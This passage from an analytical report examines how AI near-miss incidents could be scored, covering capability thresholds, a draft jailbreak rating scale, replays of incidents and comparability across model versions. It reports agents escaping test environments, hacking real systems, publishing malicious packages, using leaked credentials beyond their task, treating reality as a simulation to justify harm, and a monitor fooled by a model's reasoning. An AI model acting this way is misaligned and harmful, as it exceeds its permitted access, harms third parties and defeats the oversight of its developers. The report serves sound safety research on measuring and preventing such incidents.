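A scoring programme would need a rule for the uncertain period. If analysts use the highest level that the developer can't rule out, a developer that does little testing gets high scores. If they wait for a confirmed finding, the same developer gets low scores, because untested abilities don't count. They could regrade old events after each new finding, but then the scores for past years would keep changing. The Hugging Face breach would also need its own finding, because the model responsible was another unreleased model, not Astra, according to Axios'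 *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (a report on the models' tests and risks), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. Reasonable experts might disagree about such a case, and if each level multiplied the score by ten, their disagreement would change the score tenfold.

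The threshold also has to be for a capability relevant to the event. If an agent copies files out of a test environment, its hacking ability matters a great deal, but its knowledge of biological viruses probably doesn't. An analyst who used each model's highest capability level in any category would give some escapes far too much weight.

### How well do developers justify their thresholds?

Ideally, a developer derives a capability threshold from a probability. It decides how much risk of a given harm it will accept and models how that harm could come about. It then chooses the threshold and matching safeguards to keep the remaining risk below that limit.

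Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' published frameworks on this and other established practices, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers come from SaferAI, which also built the cyberattack models described earlier. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

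No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. If a developer never states the risk on either side of a threshold, nobody can say whether crossing it makes an escape twice or a thousand times as dangerous. Any weight a scoring programme gives the threshold is then a new judgement with no basis in the framework.

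The frameworks were also weak on loss of control, the category closest to the incidents of 2026. Most companies described open research directions instead of safeguards. Stelling and colleagues add that a model might hide dangerous abilities during tests, and then even a precisely defined threshold would give the wrong grade.

SaferAI's scores also have limits. SaferAI compared the companies with an ideal that its own staff had helped design. It graded documents, so companies got no credit for practices they hadn't written down. A company that adopted the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored only 54%.

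The assessment also predates the changes of 2026. Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. OpenAI now also prepares safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. It held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its standards. These steps make the decisions more demanding, but OpenAI still makes them itself, with possible review by an internal advisory group and oversight by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

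Baselines also complicate comparisons between companies. Many thresholds concern how much a model adds to what people could already do, so developers must decide what to compare it with. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question. Two companies with different baselines could put equally capable models on opposite sides of a threshold.

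### The draft Jailbreak Rating Framework

In November 2026 the Forum released the Jailbreak Rating Framework, a draft scale with an explicit baseline. It applies to jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3.

| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | The model attacks about as well as it would without safeguards |
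| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one specific action or target | It works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person must steer the model | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

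Capability gain and scope measure severity, while the two "ease" scores measure likelihood. The four scores together produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most because it acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest.

An invented example shows why the Forum might want a ceiling and a floor. If raters simply added the scores, a jailbreak with 0 for capability gain and 3 for everything else would total 9. One with 3 for capability gain and 1 for everything else would total 6, even though only the second gives attackers something new. A ceiling prevents the first from ranking higher, and a floor prevents a jailbreak that unlocks a model's full abilities from looking trivial just because it is hard to find.

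The baseline rises as models and tools improve, so a jailbreak that scores 3 for capability gain today might score 0 in 2028. Criminals can already pay somebody to flood a website with traffic, so a jailbreak that gets a model to do the same scores 0 unless the resulting attack is better than what they can buy. A jailbreak that scores 0 can still be harmful, and developers should handle it through their ordinary policies and security procedures.

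Anthropic had published an early draft of a similar scale in July, with levels from CJS-0 to CJS-4, each meant to be several times as serious as the one below. One of its examples uses Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that got a model to find it then would have been severe if no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would get the lowest level today because every scanner detects the flaw. Anthropic's raters may raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, but they may not lower it.

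The Forum advises against relying on its scale for now, according to Tom's Hardware. Kumari reports in *Explained*, a *Business Standard* article, that the Forum plans to test this first version on different jailbreaks and has invited comments until 21 December 2026.

Even a finished version would not suit agents' own near-misses. The ease of discovering and deploying a jailbreak has no meaning when there is no attacker. The baseline doesn't transfer well either. It makes sense to ignore a jailbreak that gives criminals only what they could buy elsewhere, since they could do the same harm without it. But an escaped agent that floods a hospital's website does harm that nobody had planned, even if criminals could have bought an identical attack. An agent's near-miss should instead be compared with what would have happened if the agent had stayed in its test environment.

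### Near-misses as grounds for an international alert

A different proposal is based on both what happened in the event and what the model could do. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure with eight criteria for deciding when one country should involve others in an AI incident. It has three outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate their response, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

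Reviewers first discard events that AI did not help to cause or that fall outside the scheme's scope. They then escalate immediately if a model helped with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, if a model's weights were copied out of the company, or if the developer lost control of a model. They do this even if no harm has occurred, because waiting for proof could leave no time to respond. The remaining criteria cover groups of related events, the severity of harm, its spread across borders, and permanent damage.

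Under the last criterion, which covers near-misses, reviewers issue an alert if a narrowly averted incident revealed a failure that could affect other systems or countries. Gomez and Machado describe these in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* as near-misses that reveal risks nobody has adequately reduced and that concern other developers or countries.

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten cases. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no response. In one of the alert cases, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million login tokens. The actual harm was 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, but could have been 4 or 5 if criminals had found the database first. The reviewers discarded the case of an alleged plot to use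 the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

The scheme is more useful for deciding whom to warn than for scoring. Every near-miss that passes the last criterion triggers the same alert, regardless of how many barriers were left. Gomez and colleagues also excluded how long an incident went undetected, because they consider that a property of the monitoring and not of the incident. That makes sense for decisions about warning other governments, but weak monitoring is some of the most useful evidence in a test of safety culture. The same team designed the criteria and judged the test cases, and acknowledges that other assessors might decide differently.

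Gomez and colleagues' comparison with existing law helps explain why so few near-misses reach outsiders. They found no binding AI rules that required companies to report near-misses. As of April 2026, California's law and the EU's AI Act mostly required confirmed harm before a developer had to report. In most cases an early warning is visible only to the developer, which has the least reason to report it.

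### Two identical escapes with different scores

In this invented example, which also uses invented weights, developers A and B each have an agent that escapes from a test environment, with one barrier remaining. The two cases are identical except that B's model is one capability tier higher. The programme gives 10 points to an event with one barrier left and multiplies this by a weight that rises tenfold with each tier.

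| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Barriers left | 1 | 1 |
| Barrier points | 10 | 10 |
| Model's tier | 2 | 3 |
| Tier weight | 10 | 100 |
| Score | 100 | 1,000 |

B's score is ten times A's, which may be right as a measure of danger, because a more capable agent can do more with the same access. The IAEA's layer scale similarly gives a higher rating when the worst possible outcome is more serious.

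When a researcher uses the scores to judge how careful each company is, the result can depend on the tier weights. Suppose A has eight such escapes in a year, each scored 100, and B has one, scored 1,000. B's total is higher than A's 800, so B looks worse even though A let out eight times as many agents. A culture survey that correctly rated B as more careful would then appear wrong. If the weights tripled from one tier to the next instead of rising tenfold, A's total would be 240 and B's 90, and the survey would appear right. No evidence exists for choosing between the two sets of weights.

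Capability is a confounder, an outside factor that can create or hide a link between two others. The companies with the strongest models may have larger safety teams, or they may be under more pressure to release products quickly. Either way, their culture ratings and near-miss scores could be correlated even if culture had no effect on near-misses. Developers also declare their own thresholds, so a cautious company that announces a higher tier as soon as it can't rule one out would raise its own scores, while a less cautious one would keep its scores low by waiting.

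### Reporting capability and barriers separately

The simplest remedy is to report the number of remaining barriers and the model's tier separately instead of multiplying them. A programme could report both escapes as "one barrier left" and state the model's tier beside each. A regulator could still treat B's escape as more urgent, and a researcher studying safety culture could use the number of barriers alone.

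This removes the arbitrary weights, but capability still affects the number of barriers left because a stronger agent gets past more of them. Suppose two companies have the same barriers, which fail independently 10% of the time against a tier 2 model and 30% of the time against a tier 3 model. The chance of getting past two barriers is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% for the weaker model and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% for the stronger one. With the same number of tests, the company with the stronger model would have nine times as many of these events.

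It isn't obvious that a researcher should correct for all of this difference. A careful company strengthens its safeguards as its models improve, so a company that didn't may deserve its worse record. A fairer indicator of care might be whether each barrier the company had promised for that tier was in place and working when the event began. The agent's abilities can't affect that unless the agent had tampered with the barriers beforehand. However, an investigator needs a list of promised barriers, and Stelling and colleagues found that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance.

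Another remedy is to compare companies only when their models are in the same tier. The tier weight then cancels out, but the comparison works only if the tiers mean the same thing at each company. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity has no agreed equivalent elsewhere, so an independent body would have to give every company's models the same tests. Models in the same tier could still differ in capability, since one that barely crosses a threshold gets the same label as one far above it.

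There are also very few companies to compare. Four developers form six pairs, but if two are in each tier, only two pairs can be compared within a tier. A culture measure no better than a coin toss would order both pairs correctly a quarter of the time. If only one developer has a model in the top tier, there is no other developer to compare it with, so the near-misses of the most capable model drop out of the test.

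## Can re-running the model measure part of the missing probability?

Unlike a reactor failure, an incident involving an AI agent can be re-run approximately, as often as investigators like, by having a saved copy of the model continue from a saved record of its work. A replay is a set of these re-runs, isolated from the outside world, that starts from the recorded state of an incident and counts how often the event goes further. For some branches of the event tree, this count could replace an expert's guess.

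### How a replay works

In the layer-scale illustration, an engineer stopped a hypothetical agent after it had entered its developer's network. To replay that event, investigators need the exact model version, its settings, a copy of the network, and a record of everything the agent had read and done by then. They rebuild the network as a sealed simulation and remove one barrier, in this case the engineer, leaving the others in place. Before the first run, they also have to define "going further", for example as obtaining the access key to the model's weights within the next 200 actions.

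Investigators let the agent continue, then reset everything and repeat. The runs differ because a language model generates its words partly at random, and a small early difference can lead to a different plan. If the agent gets the key in 12 of 200 runs, the estimated probability is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the true rates compatible with the count) of about 3.5% to 10%. Investigators can also restore a barrier that was missing on the day and count how many runs it stops.

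### Removing the safety driver

Developers of self-driving cars already use a version of this method. During road tests, a trained driver takes over when a crash seems possible, so the crash record understates how often the software would have crashed on its own. Waymo simulates what would have happened without the takeover. Its engineers start from the traffic situation recorded when the driver took over, let the driving software continue, and model how other road users would have reacted.

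In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, who worked for Waymo, applied this method to 6.1 million miles driven with safety drivers around Phoenix, Arizona, and a much smaller distance driven without them. They counted 47 collisions and other contacts, many of them minor. Of these, 18 actually happened and 29 occurred in simulation, so counting only real events would have missed more than half.

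The method suits cars well because the simulated period is usually short, the physics is well understood, a collision is easy to recognise, and engineers can compare simulated crashes with real ones. An AI agent, by contrast, may run for hours, and what it does next can depend on almost anything it finds on a network.

### What replays of AI incidents have found

The clearest AI example is one of the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. An internal research model had broken into another company's systems, recognised that the company was real, and stopped. For its September analysis, Anthropic restarted the model from that point many times and let it take up to ten actions each time. The model stopped in only 5.5% of these replays. The original outcome may therefore have been luck, which a near-miss score is supposed to reveal.

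The model might have stopped later, though. If it had a new 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, about 43% of runs would have stopped within 100 actions and 94% within 500. But if the model keeps going once it has reasoned that it should, the attack could have gone on indefinitely. Anthropic is unsure which is closer to the truth, and longer replays could help settle it.

Anthropic also replayed the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, this time with an added barrier, a message reminding the model to touch only the systems named in its task. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since reading the reminder. Without a reminder it never stopped. An analyst using the layer scale would have to count the reminder as present or absent, but the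 replays show how quickly its effect weakens.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run a similar test of whether several OpenAI models would carry out supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people install. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes an isolated environment with no internet access, where the model started from a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

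Help Net Security does not give the number of runs. The smallest number per model that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. If each model had 48 runs, the 95% intervals are roughly 18–43% for Astra and 2–17% for Sol. The difference between the models would then be hard to explain by chance, but either measured rate could be far from the true rate. GPT-5.5's true rate could still be as high as 6%.

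These rates apply to an agent that has already failed at its task and has no working filter or human supervisor. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply to use its best judgement, whereas a person might have said no. OpenAI found the opposite ranking in a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results could be correct, since most coding tasks don't put an agent in the position that AISI tested. The rate from AISI's starting point is more relevant to a near-miss score, because the score is calculated on the condition that the failures up to that point have already happened.

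### How many runs does a small probability need?

Replay works well for common outcomes but badly for rare ones. If the agent goes further with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all end harmlessly is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n when all n runs are harmless.

The table uses an illustrative cost of $168 per run. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports this as the median for GPT-6.2 Astra in a difficult hacking exercise, where a typical run took 15.4 hours. Replays that start close to the end of an incident would be cheaper.

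| Runs, none of which went further | Highest compatible rate | Cost at $168 per run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | $16,800 |
| 300 | 1% | $50,400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $504,000 |
| 300,000 | 10⁻⁵ | $50 million |
| 3,000,000 | 10⁻⁶ | $504 million |

At GPT-6 Astra's median cost of $429 per run, the runs in the last row would cost about $1.3 billion. A developer could afford to test whether a branch has a probability above 1%, but not whether a whole event falls below the NRC's precursor threshold of one in a million.

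Even a few hundred replays would settle some disputes. If the true probability in the Hugging Face illustration were 1 in 100, as one analyst estimated, 300 replays would all end harmlessly only about 5% of the time, so that result would be strong evidence against the estimate. It would barely help distinguish a probability of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000.

Dividing the path into branches greatly reduces the number of runs needed. Suppose three things must happen in turn before a catastrophe, and replays show that each has a probability below 1%, given the ones before it. The probability of all three is then below one in a million. About 400 clean runs per branch, or 1,200 in total, are enough for 95% confidence in all three bounds together. Nuclear engineers check their plant models part by part in the same way.

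The second and third sets of runs should start from states that agents reach after getting through the previous branch, or they will miss the dependence between barriers. But if all 400 runs of the first branch were clean, no agent got through it, so there is no such state to start from. Researchers would have to write one, and it might lack whatever makes a model keep going. The experiment with the reminder suggests how much this could matter, since three turns of the model's own activity changed the result from 90% to 40%.

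### When the model recognises the test

AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its Astra results, because a model that notices signs of a simulation may behave differently. Hiding those signs is hard. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent inside one of its sealed environments had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of a human operator, despite initial countermeasures.

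Anthropic's results suggest that a model may behave worse when it treats its setting as fake, which would make a replayed rate too high. The usual worry is the opposite, that a model behaves well when it identifies a situation as a test, making the rate too low. In a simulation based on the recent incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, and each time it seemed to treat either the whole setting or the people in it as fake. That was correct in the simulation, but Mythos 5 had given the same justification on the real internet, despite strong evidence that it was wrong, so we can't conclude that the model is reckless only where recklessness is harmless.

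Researchers can measure how much the model's belief about its environment matters by changing that belief. In replays of the research model, Anthropic inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning. The model always stopped when the sentence said the environment was real and never stopped when it said the environment was simulated. An analyst could therefore treat the belief as a separate branch. Anthropic also replayed an earlier part of the same incident, in which the model weighed the evidence, and in 75% of those replays the model wrongly concluded that the internet was a simulation.

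Such results don't carry over reliably from one incident to another, even for the same model. When Anthropic told Mythos 5 unambiguously that it had reached the public internet, the model stopped trying to upload its package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative. AISI studied a different incident, from July, in which Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real software project. According to The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, AISI restarted the model from a standard summary of its actions and repeatedly edited the summary to say that the target was a real person unrelated to the test, but the attack rate did not fall.

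### What a simulation leaves out

Simulations can leave out accidents that happen in real incidents. When Mythos 5 published its package, security companies' scanners installed it to check it for threats. One scanner leaked its access credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's live database. An investigator building a simulation beforehand would be unlikely to include a security scanner with that fault. Simulations can also make an attack too easy. In the hacking exercise that supplied the cost figures, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

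Anthropic built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, keeping the technical steps easy so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. None of its eight production models carried out the attack, but a variant that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks did so in 38% of runs. We can infer little about the original event from the production models' results, because that event involved OpenAI's models and was much more complicated.

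One way to check the simulation is to replay an incident with nothing changed. If the agent usually does what it did in the original incident, the simulation is probably adequate for that step. A mismatch is harder to interpret. The research model's 5.5% could mean that its decision to stop was a fluke, or that the replay differed from the original in some way that mattered. In Anthropic's longer replays, another Claude model simulated the responses of the systems under attack, and Anthropic acknowledges that this can't reproduce the original environment perfectly.

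Simulation handles people worse than any other barrier. An engineer can't respond to the same alert 300 times without knowing what is coming. Waymo models the reactions of other drivers, for which there is plenty of data, but there is no comparable record of how quickly staff notice an escaped agent. Drills with different engineers would provide a few dozen observations at most.

### Random outputs and retired models

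ExecutiveGov reported from NIST's workshop that variation in outputs makes AI incidents hard to reproduce. Investigators scoring an incident want to measure that variation. They need the agent to choose among possible actions with the same probabilities as before, not to repeat its exact actions. But a thousand runs from one moment give a very precise measurement of that moment and little information about similar ones. Anthropic makes this point about its follow-up questions to Mythos 5, where extra answers from the same point in the record added little precision because they were highly correlated.

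A replay also requires the model that was involved. In October, Anthropic replayed the July attack on the software project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the record, while three other models did so in 0–13%. If Anthropic had deleted Mythos 5 and replayed the attack with one of the others, the event would have looked far less dangerous.

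The US agencies' October guidance would help with re-running the model, because it advises developers to preserve model weights, intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training) and test environments as far as an investigation needs them. According to the National Law Review, the guidance also mentions replaying an incident's recorded actions as one way to verify that strengthened controls would have caught it. Such a replay doesn't require the agent to act again. It shows whether a control would have responded to those actions, but not how likely the event was to go further.

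Anthropic has also done this kind of check. One of its monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the package incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. This is a measured case of dependent barriers, since the model's mistaken reasoning also made the monitor much less effective. But a recording can't show how an agent would respond to being stopped. Another control would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, and when Anthropic let the model continue after a block, the model often tried to get around the block.

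### The judgement that remains

Someone still has to choose where the replay starts, and that choice can change the result a great deal. In replays of the package incident that started at action 58, Mythos 5 went outside its test environment roughly 74–89% of the time, depending on what evidence Anthropic showed it. In replays that started at action 67, it did so about 45% of the time. An investigator who wanted a reassuring number could choose action 67. A fixed rule, such as always starting at the last action before the barrier that stopped the event, would remove some of this freedom.

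Someone must also decide which runs count as having gone further. Anthropic used language models to classify most of its results, and it trusts comparisons between conditions more than the absolute rates. But near-miss scoring requires the absolute rate if analysts are to multiply it by other probabilities.

Replay's biggest limitation is that it can't measure the last part of the path to the end state. In the invented example, the 6% is the chance that the agent obtains the key to the model's weights. Investigators could run another set of replays to see how often an agent with the key tries to copy the weights to an outside server. They couldn't use replays to estimate what a copy would do over the following months, or how companies and governments would respond, because no simulation of either has been validated. The score would still depend on expert judgement for that part of the path.

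## Do scores stay comparable when model versions change?

To compare companies or years, a researcher has to add up near-miss scores. The total makes sense only if a score means roughly the same thing in December as in January. AI developers replace their models within months, so keeping scores comparable is a bigger problem for them than for power plants.

### Why the NRC can pool decades of events

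NRC analysts look for trends over a rolling ten-year window, and they have also used a twenty-year one. NRC's *ASP Trend Analysis Guidance* lists the inputs for each year, including the number of precursors and the exposure time. AI incident data mostly lack a denominator like exposure time. Analysts also run the trends separately by reactor technology, event type and risk level, so that a change in one group isn't hidden in the total.

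Pooling works because reactors run for decades and operators usually replace one system at a time. An emergency diesel generator served the same purpose in 2004 as in 2024. The risk models do change, but since 2002 NRC staff have reported both model development and precursor trends in the same regular paper to the commissioners, so readers can check whether a revision might explain a trend.

Even so, the nuclear series has breaks. According to the NRC, the special threshold for initiating events has excluded most ordinary reactor trips from the count only since 1988. The models also began to cover earthquakes and high winds later. Adding a hazard can only raise an event's score, so that change can't explain why the ten years to 2024 had the fewest precursors on record. *The Accident Sequence Precursor program*, an early review of the programme's methods, compares 1984–85 with 1980–81 and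 reports consistent numbers of significant precursors, even though the methods had changed. The risk may have been stable, or a change in method may have offset a change in risk.

### How quickly AI versions change

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into a single Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for almost a year after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026 the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. These are some of the models that came out in the first half of 2026, with Epoch's scores and confidence intervals:

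| Release in 2026 | Model | Developer | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 155.6 (152.3–163.1) |
| 5 February | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 (153.8–164.1) |
| 19 February | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 155.1 (152.5–163.0) |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 156.2 (153.7–163.8) |
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Meta | 154.6 (151.1–162.4) |
| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 156.3 (153.5–163.9) |
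| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 158.6 (156.4–165.9) |
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 158.3 (154.6–165.9) |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 161.0 (158.2–169.2) |

The seven-week figure is only a rough guide to how long a version matters. Epoch counts any increase as a new lead, even when the intervals overlap, so some of the 17 changes may be noise. A model can also stay in use long after it has lost the lead. Claude Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025 and sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026.

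However, release dates don't cover models that only the developer uses, such as the one behind the Hugging Face breach. They also don't show changes outside the model. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's behaviour also depends on its prompts, memory and tools, so it can change while the underlying model stays the same.

Suppose a type of near-miss happens four times a year. In seven weeks we'd expect 4 × 7/52 = 0.54 of them, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.54), or 58%. If a new version doubled the rate, the chance of seeing none in its first seven weeks would still be 34%. Seven weeks without one rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 22 a year. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below four a year would take 39 weeks without one, and by then the lead on Epoch's index would typically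 have changed five times.

### Three changes behind one score

When scores fall after a new release, the model may have become less able or less inclined to cause trouble, the company may have improved its safeguards, or the raters may have changed their scale. All three kinds of change occur in practice. For example, newer OpenAI models attacked more often in AISI's supply-chain test, a reminder often made Mythos 5 stop in Anthropic's replays, and the Jailbreak Rating Framework has a moving baseline.

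Replays can separate the effect of the model from the effect of the safeguards, provided the old model version still exists. In this invented example, investigators replay one incident with each combination of model version and safeguards and count how often the agent goes further.

| | Old safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 5% |
| New model | 40% | 10% |

The company's new safeguards cut the rate to a quarter of its previous level and its new model doubled it, but the company's history would show only the net fall from 20% to 10%. If the next model doubles the rate again and the safeguards stay the same, the rate will return to 20%. Real results may not separate this cleanly, because a safeguard that stops the old model may do nothing against the new one.

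Checking the scale requires a different test, in which raters score an unchanged event again.

### How METR's correction changed old values

A revision in March 2026 shows what can happen to past values when a scale changes. METR estimates each model's 50% time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a person needs) that the model completes half the time. Its analysts have the model attempt about 230 tasks and fit this curve to the results:

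chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March, the fitting procedure mistakenly penalised steep curves. METR (2026) reports that removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. The penalty tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, so it exaggerated the progress between them. A researcher who had compared the old horizons with another variable would have had to redo the analysis.

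The curve can also give a strictly better record a lower score. If Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to 9, because the curve could then have fallen more steeply. Similarly, in a near-miss scale with statistically fitted weights, the treatment of trivial events could change the scores of serious ones.

### Four ways to deal with a changing scale

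A scoring programme could freeze its scale to keep old and new scores comparable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still offers the original series, which ends in November 2025, alongside the current one. But a frozen scale preserves known mistakes and stops fitting the events once new kinds of near-miss appear.

Rescoring old events on the new scale avoids this. METR could correct its past values by rerunning the calculation, because it had kept the raw results. Near-misses are harder to rescore, since a panel has to read every case again and the old report may lack a fact that the new scale requires. Anyone who rescores an early escape after the Hugging Face breach will also probably rate it higher, because they know what such escapes can lead to. The programme should at least publish the old and new scores together, or a company's record could get worse without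 any explanation.

Scoring events relative to the current frontier requires no historical data. For example, raters could rank each event against the others from the same quarter. This is adequate for comparing companies over the same period, but it hides any trend they share. If every company's near-misses became ten times as dangerous, the ranks would stay the same. The frontier is also an estimate, and Epoch's past scores can shift slightly when it adds tests and recalculates the index.

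The last option is anchoring, in which every panel scores the same set of written event descriptions along with the new events. Suppose the 2026 panel gives ten anchor events a geometric mean probability of 10⁻⁴, and the 2027 panel gives the same ten 4 × 10⁻⁴. The 2027 panel seems to be four times as severe, so an analyst divides its scores for new events by four.

That correction is imprecise. If the ratio between the panels typically varies by a factor of six from one anchor to the next, the 95% confidence interval from ten anchors would put the later panel at between 1.1 and 15 times as severe as the earlier one. Forty anchors would narrow this to between 2.2 and 7 times, but would take four times as much of the panel's time. The correction also assumes that the later panel is as severe about new kinds of event as about the anchors, which cannot be tested with anchors.

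The descriptions have to state what the model could do and which safeguards existed, or raters will assume the capabilities and safeguards they know. The descriptions should also stay secret, especially if language models do some of the rating, because a model might have seen the earlier scores in training. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private. When it left out the public ones, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell by 40%, although Anthropic said it hadn't trained on them and METR suspects that a few tasks suited the model. Two or three unusual events could distort an anchor set of ten just as easily.

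Anchoring seems the best of the four for checking culture measures, because it also corrects for different panels rating different companies. If one panel rates every company, ranking events within each period is a fallback that takes less work.

### How much an old version's record is worth

Anchoring can keep the scale steady, but it doesn't show whether the old version's record applies to the new one. Statisticians have studied this question for safety-critical software. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) write in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that the safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past experience as evidence only if it comes from an identical system under identical conditions. They think this is arguably too strict, because small changes rarely make a reliable system unreliable. Under the IEC 61508 rule, every new model version would start with no record.

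In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor states a probability for every possible failure rate and updates these as evidence arrives. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic set of probabilities consistent with them. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to a new system that assessors believe, but aren't certain, is no worse than the old one.

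In one of their examples, an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands (occasions when it has to act), and 90% sure that the new system is no worse. The probability that both beliefs are true is at least 90% − 1% = 89%. In the remaining 11%, the new system might fail every time. Before any tests, the worst-case expected failure probability is therefore 1 − 0.89 × 0.999 = 0.111.

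| Tests of the new system, all passed | 90% sure it is no worse | 99% sure it is no worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0017 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00101 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

Passing the first few tests lowers the figure sharply, since a system that always fails would not pass any. After that, the figure can't fall below 0.001 however many tests the system passes, because the assessor never claimed that the old system was better than one failure in 1,000, or that the new one was better than the old.

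Littlewood and colleagues show that simply treating the old system's record as the starting point for the new one is too optimistic, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. If the old system was terrible, the new one could be merely mediocre, and a mediocre system passes many tests that a terrible one would fail. Clean tests therefore remove less doubt than this shortcut implies. In one example where the assessor has this certainty, 100,000 clean tests leave a worst-case failure probability of 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, while the shortcut gives about 9 × 10⁻⁶.

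Old evidence can lose most of its value when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions. In its example, if the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 clean winter runs can replace only about 120 clean summer runs. The car itself doesn't change, and the paper leaves software updates to future work.

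A longer clean record for the old version can weaken the case for the new one. In some of the examples by Salako and colleagues, evidence from the old version stops helping after roughly 500 million clean runs, and further clean runs count against the new version. This happens because the assessor has a 5% doubt about whether the new version is an improvement and hasn't said when that doubt applies. As the old version's clean record grows, the worst case puts more weight on the possibility that the old version was nearly flawless and the new one is not.

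For AI models, even the first belief is hard to defend. The newer models in AISI's test carried out more attacks, so nobody should be 90% sure that the next release will be no worse in such a situation. The belief is more reasonable for safeguards. If a company adds a second independent monitor and keeps the first, the combination should fail only where the first monitor would have failed on its own.

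But this argument holds only if the monitors face the same demands as before, and a more capable agent changes those demands. Littlewood and colleagues mention that engineers reused the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance unit in Ariane 5, believing the new conditions were no more demanding. They were wrong, and the first Ariane 5 broke up within a minute of launch in 1996. Similarly, a filter with a perfect record against last year's model may fail against a more capable one.

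### Pooling by company instead of by version

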